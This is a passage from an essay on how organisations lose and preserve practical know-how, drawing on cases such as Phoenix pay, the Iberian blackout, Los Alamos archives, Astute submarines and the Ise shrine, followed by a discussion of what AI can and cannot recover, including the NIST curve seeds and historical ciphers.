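Restoring the automation took much longer. An American government report of 25 February 2016, two months after the attack, said the companies were still running in a constrained way. A company that can send crews to its substations for an evening may struggle to do so for two months.

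SANS praised the Ukrainians but warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. Robert M. Lee, founder of the security company Dragos, made a similar point in SecurityWeek's *Role of Malware in Ukrainian Power Outages Analyzed*. He expected such an attack to do less damage in Western countries but thought operators there could find it harder to recover if the power did go out. Presumably, highly automated utilities employ fewer field crews, and those crews seldom switch anything by hand.

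These are expert opinions, and nobody had compared the recovery of two such grids. The Ukrainian success was also fairly small. SANS and E-ISAC rated the attack's effect on the national power system as low, because few of the country's customers lost power and the outage was short.

### Canada's pay advisers

A person or machine has to calculate a payroll afresh every pay day, whereas a grid keeps its state. In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace the 40-year-old system that paid its 290,000 employees. It also centralised the pay work of 46 departments in Miramichi, New Brunswick. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government eliminated about 1,200 jobs for pay advisers, who processed pay and corrected errors, and created 550 jobs in Miramichi, 460 of them for advisers. It expected to save about $70 million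 a year (all sums are in Canadian dollars), mainly because it would need fewer advisers.

The plan depended on each adviser handling more employees' files. Advisers in the old departments had handled 184 each on average. The government expected 200 after the move to Miramichi, and 400 once the new Phoenix software was running. By July 2015 the Miramichi advisers could handle only about 150 each. Many experienced advisers had not moved there, and the auditors attributed most of the shortfall to a lack of training and experience.

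This happened while everyone was still using the old software, so Phoenix can't have caused it. The 460 advisers could handle 69,000 files but already had 92,000, and the managers in charge of Phoenix then sent them another 92,000. At 150 files each, handling all 184,000 would have required about 1,230 advisers, slightly more than the number of jobs the government had eliminated.

Phoenix went live in two stages, in February and April 2016, before it was ready. To stay within budget, its managers had removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the one for back pay. They had also cancelled a planned trial in one department because of serious defects and a lack of time. The consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments and running the old system alongside Phoenix, so that staff could compare the results and return to the old system if necessary. Gartner's report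 came out less than two weeks before the launch, and the managers did not consider it. Nobody had tested the contingency plan, and in all but one of its scenarios Phoenix would keep running while staff looked for a solution.

The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* reports that 30% of employees had errors in their pay in April 2016, and 51% did a year later. By the end of June 2017, the unresolved errors totalled more than half a billion dollars, counting both underpayments and overpayments, and more than 150,000 people served by the Miramichi pay centre were waiting for a request to be handled. Officials expected to spend $540 million over three years on repairs, which the auditors thought would not be enough. Queensland's health department in Australia had already spent more than $1.2 billion over eight years on similar pay problems.

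The Auditor General of Canada called Phoenix an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight", and bad software would have caused errors even with 1,200 experienced advisers. But those advisers could have caught and corrected the errors. Canada gave up the advisers and the 46 departments' direct access to the pay system before it knew whether Phoenix worked. Without that access, a clerk who could see exactly what was wrong with a colleague's pay could not correct it.

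### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, a fallback for GPS, because GPS worked so well. GPS can place a ship to within a few feet, while a skilled navigator with a sextant, which measures the height of a star or the sun above the horizon, may get within a mile and a half. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the Naval Academy dropped its course in 1998 after more than a century, and the Navy ended all such training in the fleet in 2006. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), the Navy's own account, gives 2006 as the date for the Academy too, so some lessons may have continued there after the full course ended.

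The Navy brought the training back for ships' navigators in 2011, and the Academy followed in 2015. Officers there worried that an enemy could disable GPS with a cyberattack, and one of them, Ryan Rogers, said "there's no backup". Arneson thought electrical faults and failing satellites were more likely than an attack to cause a loss of GPS.

The revived training was limited. The old course had been compulsory for second-year students, while the new one gave third-year students three hours on the stars within a general navigation course. HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* noted that students were unlikely to plot courses by the stars right away. Nearly 600 students a year also saw the method in use on summer cruises. The Academy still had its sextants and some of the knowledge, but not much practice.

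It might have had more trouble if everyone had stopped teaching the subject. The Merchant Marine Academy in New York never stopped, and an instructor there shared course materials. A private foundation of navigators who wanted to keep the skill alive once had more than 500 members, but it disbanded in 2002 as its older members died.

By 2026 the Navy was taking manual navigation more seriously. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* describes a course for ships' navigators that grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven and covers paper charts and electronic systems. Crews now have to practise celestial navigation when crossing an open ocean. The course supervisor, Walter O'Donnell, says that people who learn the manual methods first can look at an electronic display and think, "that doesn't look right."

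If O'Donnell is right, the old skill is useful every day for checking the machine, as well as in the rare emergency when it fails. The evidence is thin, consisting of an instructor's impressions and reports of crews boasting that they had sailed 3,000 miles without GPS. The pass rate among enlisted sailors rose by 17%, but that measures how they do on the course rather than at sea.

### Systems that nobody can run by hand

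Some systems act too fast for people to respond. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57, around Granada, and within 27 seconds the whole system had collapsed.

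The voltage had risen so high that generators disconnected. This removed equipment that had been holding the voltage down, so it rose further and more generators disconnected. Operators could have lowered it by connecting shunt reactors, coils that absorb the excess, but in Spain they had to do this manually. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) found that about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32 and that there was no time to connect the rest. An automatic defence began cutting off customers, which corrects a shortage of power but not excess voltage.

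Other automatic equipment separated Spain from France, which protected the rest of Europe. Relying on people to intervene manually contributed to the blackout, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports the experts' view that automation must replace manual intervention in the grid because seconds count.

Other systems have too many parts to run by hand. Suppose a card network handles 5,000 payments a second and a clerk needs ten seconds to check one. The network would need 50,000 clerks working at once, all with access to the same balances.

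For such systems the fallback has to be a safe stop, a reduced service or a second independent system. A lift with a faulty controller can stop with its brakes on. A pension office that doubts its program can pay everyone the same amount as last month, which will be right for most people. A second system helps only if it doesn't share the first one's faults, so a second copy of the same pension program would underpay the same people. A sextant is a good second system for a ship because it has nothing in common with a satellite receiver, but the position it gives may be a mile and a half out, which isn't accurate enough for entering a harbour.

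People then need to know when to switch, more than how to do the machine's work. Let p be the chance that this month's pension run is badly wrong, M the extra harm from letting it go ahead if it is, and F the harm from switching to last month's amounts for no good reason. Switching is better if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as p > F / (F + M). If a bad run would do $9 million of harm and a needless switch $1 million, the office should switch once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the run is wrong. At that point the program is still probably right, and whoever stops it will usually turn out to have raised a false alarm. Few offices reward that.

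Only someone who knows what a normal month looks like can estimate p. The Canadian department took four months after the launch to recognise that Phoenix had serious problems, although almost a third of employees had pay errors within weeks.

### Rehearsing a restart

Once a grid has stopped, people have time to act again. Most power stations need electricity from outside to run their pumps and fans before they can generate any. A few, often hydroelectric, can start without it, which engineers call a black start. Operators use such a station to power a nearby line and start another station. They build up small islands of supply and demand, keeping the two in balance, and then join the islands.

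France and Morocco also helped restore power after the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E (2025) records that the first line from France was live again at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and the link with Morocco at 13:04. According to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), Spain had eight electrical islands running by 15:30. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at 04:00. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish operator, reported that it had restored 99.95% of Spanish demand by 07:00.

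This was a good result for a task that hardly anyone involved can have done before on such a scale. But some stations failed to start on their own as planned, some lines tripped repeatedly, and grid operators had trouble communicating with local distributors and large customers. If the blackout had spread to France, the first outside help would not have been available.

European rules require a station that provides black starts to test this ability at least every three years, and to repeat the test if it fails. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that after the blackout the experts recommended testing preferably every three years or after a major event. That is close to the existing rule, so testing more stations, or using more realistic conditions, may matter more than changing the interval. In 2025 the EU's energy regulators also proposed revised rules on training and certifying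 the people who run the grid. ACER's *Recommendation No 01/2025* (2025) says these would strengthen and formalise what the best operators already do.

The North American standard is more specific about staff training. *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, issued by NERC, which sets reliability rules for the continent's grids, requires yearly restoration training for control-room operators. Staff who start the black-start stations, and field crews whose part in a restart differs from their normal work, must get at least two hours of training every two years. Each station must also pass a test at least once every three years.

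An hour a year is not much, because restarting a grid is largely a matter of remembering procedures and picturing the state of a system, the skills that pilots lost fastest. The tests can also leave out parts of a real restart. A station must start without outside power, but if it can't safely energise the conductor that connects it to the grid during the test, its staff may confirm in other ways that it is able to. Operators may check the whole restoration plan by simulation, and need to check it only every five years.

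This caution is reasonable because a full rehearsal would mean cutting off customers. But testing one station can't reveal that a grid operator and a local distributor will be unable to reach each other. Joint drills might, and the standard requires companies to take part when their regional coordinator asks. Published pass rates for any of these exercises are scarce, so the best recent evidence of how well people perform after rehearsing is the Iberian restart, which succeeded even though some equipment didn't work.

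### The price of keeping a skill idle

Training itself is cheap. If 1,000 field workers in a region each spent an hour a year on restart training, at $100 an hour, it would cost $100,000 a year. The Iberian blackout affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. If the training ended such a blackout one hour sooner, and an hour of electricity were worth only $1 to each person, the gain would be $60 million. With one such blackout every 20 years, that averages $3 million a year, 30 times the cost of the training.

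The main expense is keeping enough people and equipment. A company that wants to recover as the Ukrainians did needs breakers that can be operated by hand and crews who live nearby, and it must pay those crews every year, whether or not anything goes wrong.

If Canada had kept its experienced advisers for one more year while it tested Phoenix, it would have given up about $70 million in expected savings and also paid to keep the old system running. In 2017, officials expected to spend $540 million on repairs over three years. On a rough comparison of these two figures, the extra year would have been worth paying for if it had at least a 13% chance of preventing the failure. The auditors' findings suggest the chance was much higher, because a trial in one department would have exposed missing functions that the managers already knew about.

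The Navy's case for sextant training has less support from past losses. None of these accounts mentions a ship that came to harm in the years when its officers couldn't use a sextant. The case depends on the risk of a future war or breakdown, which nobody can estimate well. Cases such as Phoenix also give a one-sided picture, because auditors don't investigate organisations that dropped an old skill and never missed it.

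Canada is now replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, at an estimated cost of more than $4.2 billion. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) found that in September 2025 Miramichi still had a backlog of more than 233,000 pay transactions, 7% of them over six years old. This time the government plans to run both systems until every department has moved. In January 2026 it shortened the changeover by about three years, partly to avoid the expense of running both.

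## Ways of preserving know-how, and what they cost

Canada's plan to run two pay systems at once will preserve the old know-how, because people will keep using it. Running both is expensive, and most organisations that stop doing something choose a cheaper method. They can file the written records, interview the people who are leaving, or have those people train successors. If they can afford it, they can also continue production on a smaller scale.

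| Way of preserving | What it carries | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Written records | Designs, measurements and procedures that somebody thought to write down | Manual skill, judgement, and whatever everyone took for granted |
| Recorded interviews | Reasons for decisions, past mistakes, tricks of the trade | Anything the interviewer doesn't ask about or the expert doesn't notice doing |
| Apprenticeship | Judgement, habits, and answers to questions that nobody foresaw | Work that has stopped, so that the teacher can't demonstrate it |
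| Continued production | Most of the above, as well as tools, suppliers and regular correction of mistakes | Often, an explanation of why the method works |

### Records that survived and drawings that went missing

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores in today's American warheads. It shut down in 1989 after a raid by the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. The staff had documented their work since 1952, and hundreds of boxes of reports, laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and illustrations went to a vault in Denver, where people nearly forgot about them (Coggeshall, 2020, *Raiders of the Lost Archive*).

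Los Alamos now relies on the plant's production records. Jason Kritter, who runs the laboratory's data division, wrote in the spring 2026 issue of its magazine that they help staff make better-informed decisions. He gives no example and does not say how much staff still had to work out for themselves. Keeping the boxes took little more than storage space for some thirty years, until somebody needed them. A plant that closes after a raid is unlikely to get an orderly handover, so it mattered that people had written things down as they worked.

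Other records in the same weapons complex were in a worse state. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classified Nuclear Weapon Drawings Missing at Labs* (2014) quotes a March 2014 report by the Energy Department's inspector general on the drawings that weapons sites are supposed to keep. The sites could not always find the "as-built" documents, which record how workers actually made a weapon or part. Officials at Pantex, the assembly plant, were "concerned and surprised" at how hard these were to find.

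At Los Alamos, the computer system let people change drawings without an approved notice. When the inspectors asked about changes to one drawing, officials could not explain them but "assumed" that somebody had needed them, like a programmer who finds the unexplained one-day delay for pay group 7. The inspector general concluded that neither NNSA nor its sites had ever made maintaining this information a priority, and that gaps could lead to slow and expensive recovery work.

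Part of the difference may be that nobody was altering the Rocky Flats boxes. Drawings still in use keep changing, so they need someone to maintain them.

Finding records costs more than storing them. The research library at Los Alamos National Laboratory holds tens of millions of items. The laboratory reports that a new high-speed scanner saved 36 hours of labour on six boxes in a trial. At six hours a box, it would save 3,000 hours on 500 boxes, more than a year and a half of one person's work. Staff still have to find the right page after scanning, and the laboratory has built an AI search tool called Terrier for this.

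### Interviews and teaching at Los Alamos

A small team at Los Alamos films experienced staff explaining their technical work and how they made decisions. It has made more than 100 recordings in eight years, about one a month. Many of the speakers were close to retirement. Managers encourage people to come forward, so the collection probably misses those who left suddenly or thought their work too ordinary to record.

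Ron Cosimi, a retired physicist who directed nuclear tests, said in the magazine that the laboratory needs such recordings because the staff who ran the tests were too busy to write much down. Knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone."

Interviews are a good way to preserve reasons. A retired programmer might explain the delay for pay group 7 in one minute, if the interviewer had noticed it and asked. Rocketdyne's interviewers improved their chances by asking which parts of the F-1 engine had given trouble. But people who watch a recording twenty years later cannot ask questions, and no interview could have revealed that an impurity in Fogbank mattered, because the people who made Fogbank did not know it.

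Engineers developing the new W93 warhead at Los Alamos are trying to record their decisions as they make them, so that nobody has to reconstruct the reasons from memory decades later. One of them, Dominic Simone, expects this to save time on the next weapon, but nobody can check that until another weapon is developed.

Teaching takes far more time. The laboratory runs a three-year course for 10 to 15 of its physicists, who spend up to 20 hours a week on it. At 46 working weeks a year, that is as much as 2,760 hours for each student. A class of 15 could spend 41,400 hours, or about 23 years of one person's full-time work, not counting the teachers' time. The course is only part of the training. Leslie Sherrill, a physicist there, says it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in weapons design.

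An organisation therefore needs successors in training long before anyone leaves. If E is the number of experienced people it needs, Y the years each works once trained, and T the years of training, then the number in training at any time has to be about

(E / Y) × T

If a group needs 40 designers, and each trains for seven and a half years and then works for 20, it must replace two a year and have 15 people in training at any time. If it stops hiring to save money and later runs short, replacements will take seven and a half years to train.

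The laboratory also tries to make learning quicker. It estimates that a new online guide for the W93 team saves each newcomer 55 hours of searching for information, which is less than 1% of the working time in five years. Some of the three-year course is also moving online, and John Scott, one of its instructors, plans to add recorded lectures that students can watch at any time. These changes make the course easier to run, but a recorded lecture has some of the weaknesses of a recorded interview. No teacher there can give students practice in a full nuclear test, because the last one was in 1992.

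### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain's Astute class of nuclear-powered submarines, ordered in 1997, shows how costly a long break in production can be. The Ministry of Defence later asked RAND, an American research institute, to draw lessons from the project for future managers. In its 2011 study, RAND attributed much of the trouble to the gap since the previous class, the Vanguard, which Britain had designed almost 20 years before.

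During the gap, employment at the Barrow shipyard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. The yard built surface ships, which kept some people busy but are much simpler than submarines. Many suppliers of submarine parts left the business. The ministry also cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four because it believed the builder could supervise itself. Construction fell years behind before the ministry understood how bad things were. The ministry was losing its ability to be what RAND calls an "informed and intelligent customer", much like the "smart buyers" NASA hoped to train by taking apart an F-1.

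The yard's old drawings would not have been enough to restore the skills. They contained little detail, and craftsmen relied on years of experience to decide how to build from them. New design software produced drawings with detailed instructions, which the workers were not used to following. Both the drawings and the workers' habits had to change, which delayed construction further.

In 2003 the ministry brought in about 100 designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About a dozen worked at Barrow and the rest in the United States. They set up the design software, began the detailed drawings and taught the yard to fit out sections of the hull before joining them. One of their colleagues eventually took charge of the whole project. Britain could buy this help because an ally had kept designing and building submarines, while NNSA had no comparable source of help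 with Fogbank.

By 2009, British auditors expected the contract to cost £1.35 billion (53%) more than the original price, and the first submarine was 57 months late. The gap was only one cause. The ministry had given responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine. Its contract also paid the yard partly by how much pipe and cable it installed, so workers installed some before the design was ready and later had to rip it out. An experienced customer might have avoided these mistakes, so it's hard to separate bad management from lost know-how.

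RAND criticised the ministry for not foreseeing the effect of the gap or allowing for it in the price and schedule, but did not conclude that Britain should have kept building.

A few years later Britain paid to avoid another gap. The government had postponed the next class of submarines in 2010, so it slowed work on the Astutes to keep the yard occupied. According to the National Audit Office's *The Major Projects Report 2011*, decisions to slow construction had added nearly £1 billion to the cost of the seven boats in three years and delayed them by an average of 28 months. The Navy would have too few submarines for part of the following decade.

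Stretching out the work accounted for £1 billion of the increase of just over £1.9 billion since the original approval, about as much as all the technical difficulties and changes in capability combined. Not all of the £1 billion went toward preserving skills, because the government was also trying to reduce its short-term spending. The auditors judged that the cuts and delays were not value for money.

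Keeping only a core of experts would be cheaper. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) advised the ministry to retain some designers, engineers and draughtsmen when there was little work. Two years later, the American navy had no nuclear submarine design under way for the first time since it began designing them. RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) advised it to consider starting the next design early and spreading the work out. According to DefenceTalk, John Schank, who led that study, said that letting the skills decay and rebuilding them would cost more than keeping some designers at work. These savings are forecasts, and keeping a core of designers does not preserve welders or suppliers.

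Britain is now spending heavily on continued production. In July 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced £8.4 billion for nuclear submarines and said the money would support 22,000 apprenticeships (*Burnham drives defence to deliver security and growth in every postcode*, 2026). That is about £380,000 per apprenticeship, but the money also pays for the submarines, so the cost of the skills alone is unclear.

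### The Ise shrine

Every 20 years, carpenters in Japan rebuild the Ise shrine, the most sacred in Shinto. They take down its wooden buildings and put up identical ones, a practice that began in 690. Associated Press' *Japan's most sacred Shinto shrine has been rebuilt every 20 years* describes the current rebuilding, the 63rd, which began in 2025 and will end in 2033. The work covers 125 buildings and costs $390 million, or about $20 million for each year of the cycle.

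The shrine's carpenters keep their skills across an interval that did great damage at Barrow. One reason is that a rebuilding takes eight or nine years, so only about eleven years pass between the end of one and the start of the next. Ten carpenters' studios stay at the shrine permanently. A carpenter who works from 20 to 65 will take part in at least two rebuildings, and can learn in one and teach in another. The carpenters also build the same buildings each time, whereas a navy wants a new submarine to differ from the last.

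Besides carpenters, rebuilding the Ise shrine requires materials that take years or centuries to grow. The roofs use reeds over two metres long, which take about eight years to grow. The timber comes from cypresses, some of them 300 years old, so foresters plant trees they will not live to see felled. Ross reports in *Japan Kicks Off Sacred Ise Shrine Rebuild Using 13,000 Cypress Trees* that the shrine's own forests supply only about a quarter of the timber for the current rebuilding. The original target date for full self-sufficiency was 2123.

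Regular rebuilding also needs funding. According to the Encyclopedia of Shinto's *Shikinensengū*, the money has come from public funds, a medieval rice tax on every resident, grants under the shoguns and, since the Second World War, a religious corporation with popular support. Governments had political reasons too. Sand's *A History of Timelessness* describes how the state took control of the shrines in the late nineteenth century and made them a symbol of imperial power. Many other shrines that once rebuilt regularly have stopped.

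Even at Ise, civil wars interrupted the work, and the inner shrine was not rebuilt for 124 years after 1462. The architectural historian Inoue argues in *The Roots of Ise Shrine and the Folk Architecture of Sulawesi* that when work resumed, the priests and carpenters did not remember the buildings exactly and reconstructed them imprecisely, so today's shrine differs from the original. If that is right, they recovered the ability to build a shrine but not the old design, and most visitors would not notice the difference.

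Ise cannot sustain the craft by itself, because some of its carpenters come from outside and need other work between rebuildings. In November 2026, a Japanese company that built and restored temples and shrines went bankrupt. It was one of the few still using traditional techniques, according to *Traditionsreiche Tempelrestaurierung in Japan verliert weiteren spezialisierten Handwerksbetrieb* (Ziegler, 2026).

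### How to tell whether preservation works

Continuous work preserves the most know-how and usually costs the most, but it exposes losses early. If Ise's last reed grower retired, the carpenters would find out by the next rebuilding. An archive costs little, but its owner may learn that it is incomplete only when somebody needs it, after the people who could fill the gaps have died. Some arrangements fall in between, such as keeping the Pantex assembly plant ready during the Fogbank delay, but the $24 million spent on that covered only one year.

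An owner can cheaply test whether an archive's documents can be found by requesting a random sample of them. Suppose staff request 100 drawings and find them all. If 3% of the collection were missing, the chance of finding all 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the share missing is probably lower than 3%. The inspector general's findings suggest that the weapons sites had not been running such tests often enough.

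Even when a drawing survives, people may not be able to build from it. The direct test is to have people who never did the job attempt it using only what the organisation has preserved. Collins's laser builders unintentionally ran this test, and the written sources proved insufficient. Nobody has tried it with Rocketdyne's volumes on the F-1. The test is most useful while the old experts are still alive, because they can supply whatever is missing. But it can cost almost as much as making the product, which is presumably why few organisations do it.

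Los Alamos measures its efforts by recordings made, hours saved and people taught, including the 4,000 employees who have taken an introductory course since 2019. None of these figures shows that the laboratory can do something it would otherwise have forgotten. Its use of the Rocky Flats records comes closest to showing this, but the evidence is a manager's general statement, with no comparison to work done without the records.

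Comparisons between organisations provide slightly better evidence. Electric Boat had skills that Barrow lacked, and an obvious difference was that the American yard had kept designing submarines, but it also had a richer customer. Evidence that a programme has prevented a loss is hard to find, partly because a successful programme leaves no loss to observe.

### The case for letting knowledge go

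A sceptic could reply that organisations are usually right to let know-how lapse. Most discontinued products stay discontinued, and nobody can tell in advance which ones people will want again. When the government closed the Fogbank factory, it had no plans to refurbish the warhead that later needed the material.

This is a good argument against keeping production lines open just in case, but a weaker one against keeping records. Let q be the chance that somebody will need the know-how, S what having it would then save, and K the cost of keeping it. Preservation pays if

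q × S > K

Suppose a manufacturer has dropped 1,000 products and will need to revive one in 100 of them, and that good records would save $5 million each time. The expected saving is $50,000 a product, so records that cost $10,000 a product are worth keeping, even though nobody will ever open 990 of the 1,000 files. A production line that costs $2 million a year is not worth keeping. The manufacturer can afford to keep all the files, so it doesn't have to guess which ten products it will revive.

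Keeping everything makes an archive harder to search, and an old document can mislead, like the 1960s requirement that wasted years of work on the B61 programme. Records also capture less of what practitioners know than other methods do, so a cheap policy may preserve the drawings but not the skill. That may be sensible for a product that will probably never return, provided the owner budgets for relearning, as RAND advised.

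The sceptic's argument is much weaker for a system still in use. A pension office knows that its program will need changes, because governments keep changing pension rules. It doesn't know which rule will change next, so it can't safely let its staff forget any part of the program.

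## Using AI to recover and explain lost knowledge

If the pension office could relearn parts of the program in an afternoon, it could safely let its staff forget them. This is the most serious objection to worrying about lost know-how. Fogbank was expensive to recover, and the F-1 engine would have been, because people had to do the searching, reading and experimenting. If AI can do most of that work in hours, there is much less reason to pay for people to retain the knowledge.

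The manufacturer with 1,000 discontinued products could expect good records to save it $50,000 per product. If interviewing the people who made each product saved as much and cost $10,000, the interviews would be worth holding. But if AI could work out most of what those people would have said, the interviews might save only $5,000 per product, which is less than they cost, and the manufacturer should stop holding them.

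AI may also make it affordable to follow Naur's advice and replace a dead program instead of reviving it. Few organisations can do this with a program that took decades to write. If agents could write a new pension program from the regulations in a month, the office would have less need to know why the old one was written the way it was.

### What AI recovered in 2026

One recovery concerned numbers in an American standard for digital signatures, adopted in 2000. Computers use these signatures to prove who sent a message. The standard relies on mathematical curves, each derived from a starting number called a seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected that it had picked them to produce curves with a weakness only it knew about.

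In the best-known account, quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA employee Jerry Solinas made the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves from a joke phrase, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither Solinas nor the colleague who wrote the code could remember the exact words, and people searched for them for years. Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the story, and the model solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on the computer's clock.

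The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026), he describes writing his own version of the procedure and getting the published seeds. The procedure produces ten seeds. Each is 160 bits long, so a wrong procedure would have practically no chance of producing even one.

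The result also makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. One suggested way of planting it needed about 70 bits of freedom in choosing a seed, or 2⁷⁰ possibilities. Valsorda calculates that someone who could pick only the clock time and one of the first few valid seeds had barely 30 bits, or about a billion possibilities, which is about a trillionth of the number needed.

Human memory had misled the search. Solinas died in 2023, and a filmed archival interview would probably have preserved the wrong story. In this case, a machine working from the published numbers did better than the people involved did from memory, which supports the objection.

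Hobbyists had similar success with old video games. They used to spend years working out a finished game's source code, and 404 Media reported in October 2026 that they were now using AI to do it. Others used AI to read historical ciphers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, solved an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Church needed to learn "very little" about code-breaking or the period. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, checked the solution. By mid-October people had used AI to solve most of the ciphers on the list, nearly all within a month.

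The letter had sat in an online archive because no historian thought it was worth the work, which could have taken weeks without digital tools. Church said that historians had more important problems to solve. Much other lost knowledge may also be recoverable, but no one has thought it worth the time.

Staff at Los Alamos calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index the laboratory's eight decades of weapons papers. The AI tool Terrier now lets researchers search more than two million of them. Its builders first interviewed weapons experts to map how the main concepts were connected, which was slow. Language models now summarise the documents and pick out keywords, and experts can review the results. When a user asks a question, Terrier returns passages from the documents instead of a general answer written by the AI.

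Jennifer Roos, who leads the technical work, told Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine that most of the people who created the information were gone. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages Terrier, still thought that "having humans curate the documents would be better" if they had the time. The magazine gives no figure for how often Terrier misses an important document.

### Answers that can be checked

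In all these cases the evidence had survived, and in most of them people could easily test an answer. Valsorda could compare the seeds with the published ones. TechSpot pointed out that game code suits AI agents because a computer can compare the rebuilt game with the original. A Terrier user can read the document. In *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (Schneier, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier made the general point that AI is good at tasks that involve a lot of searching and testing.

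For ciphers, there is a formula for when an answer can be checked. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in the 1940s that a short coded message can have many sensible solutions, while a long one usually has only one. The length at which the false solutions run out is about

n = log₂(K) / D

where K is the number of possible keys and D measures how much the patterns of the language restrict each letter. If a cipher replaces each letter of the English alphabet with another, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ keys, and log₂(K) is about 88. D is roughly 3.2 for English, so n is about 28 letters. With ten letters, a solver could find many keys that give plausible English, and nothing in the message would show which was right.

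Someone at Vals AI asked an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, to choose and solve an unsolved cipher, and told it to avoid ciphers that might support many plausible answers. The model chose a two-line cipher attributed to a book of 1653 and produced a solution in 44 minutes, but readers of Schneier's blog linked to an attempted refutation and asked whether the cipher had appeared in the original book.

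The Indus script, from cities that flourished about 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, is a much harder case. The inscriptions are typically about five signs long. Nobody knows what language they record, and some scholars doubt that they record one at all. Ars Technica's *What happens when you put AI to work deciphering lost languages?* (2026) notes that every ancient language deciphered so far needed an anchor, usually a bilingual text such as the Rosetta Stone or a known related language. The Indus script has no agreed anchor of either kind.

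In November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator had used Claude to read nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) describes the method. The two assumed that most signs stood for whole words and that many seals carried names and titles. Claude then tested which of three languages of India, Old Tamil, Sanskrit or Munda, gave the most fitting names, and Old Tamil did best. As a control, they scrambled the signs and ran the test again.

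The control was sensible but not enough. Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran the same code with Japanese and could "read" a seal in that language too. If the method can find a meaning in a language the carvers almost certainly did not speak, finding one in Tamil is weak evidence. The Tamil reading came from the same model family that traced the NSA's seeds, and the main difference between the two cases is that the seeds allowed a decisive test.

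AI also produces plausible answers faster than people can check them. LaLIST's *Des centaines de textes historiques « déchiffrés » par l'IA* (2026), a notice from a French research-information service, warns that internet users have produced more decipherments than anyone can seriously validate. Hundreds of others may not get the expert attention that Church's letter received.

### Losses that leave no evidence

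AI may be unable to recover some lost knowledge, most clearly the reasons that nobody wrote down. Even the story of the seeds has such a gap. Valsorda lists 21 seeds that the NSA's procedure produces and that meet the known criteria, but the standards contain only ten of them. Somebody, or some faulty code, rejected the other eleven. Valsorda and the Anthropic team considered several explanations for this, but none fit well.

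The pension office has the same problem with the one-day delay for pay group 7. An AI can find the lines of code that cause the delay, state what they do and suggest that a bank once needed the extra day, or that another office uses it to deduct court debts. Both explanations fit the code equally well. A tool like Terrier might find a letter from the bank in seconds if one survives in a filing cabinet. But if the arrangement was made by telephone and never recorded, a better model could make better guesses but not confirm them.

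Rebuilt games have this limitation too. A finished game normally contains none of its programmers' comments, so an exact match recovers what the code does but reveals little about why. This hardly matters to a player, but an office that must change its program next year may need to know the reason.

AI can also produce a correct answer that nobody can explain. In November 2026 Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accept the proof's 17.4 million lines of code, but nobody can explain why the result is true. Mathematicians can still rely on the theorem. A maintenance team could likewise use a program that nobody can explain, but could not safely change it without the AI's help.

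Manual skills are often easy to check, but each attempt costs money. A TEA laser either produces a beam or does not, and a test firing shows whether an F-1 engine works. Rocketdyne's 1992 estimate allowed $100 million for four test engines and a spare, or $20 million each. At that price, 1,000 trial engines would cost $20 billion, whereas an AI can try thousands of keys on a cipher for almost nothing. Computer models can replace some of these trials if someone has shown that the models are accurate.

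An AI could read all twenty of Rocketdyne's volumes on the F-1 in minutes and answer a young welder's questions about them. This would help greatly, because hardly anyone can navigate the archive. The welder would still have to learn to weld by practice, and the AI could not pass on a trick that no worker had mentioned.

AI might have helped more with Fogbank. Searching the old records could not have shown that the impurity mattered. Scientists later discovered this by investigating the material, and an AI might have shortened that work by suggesting which differences to examine. This would have been new research, and staff would still have needed a plant where they could test the suggestions.

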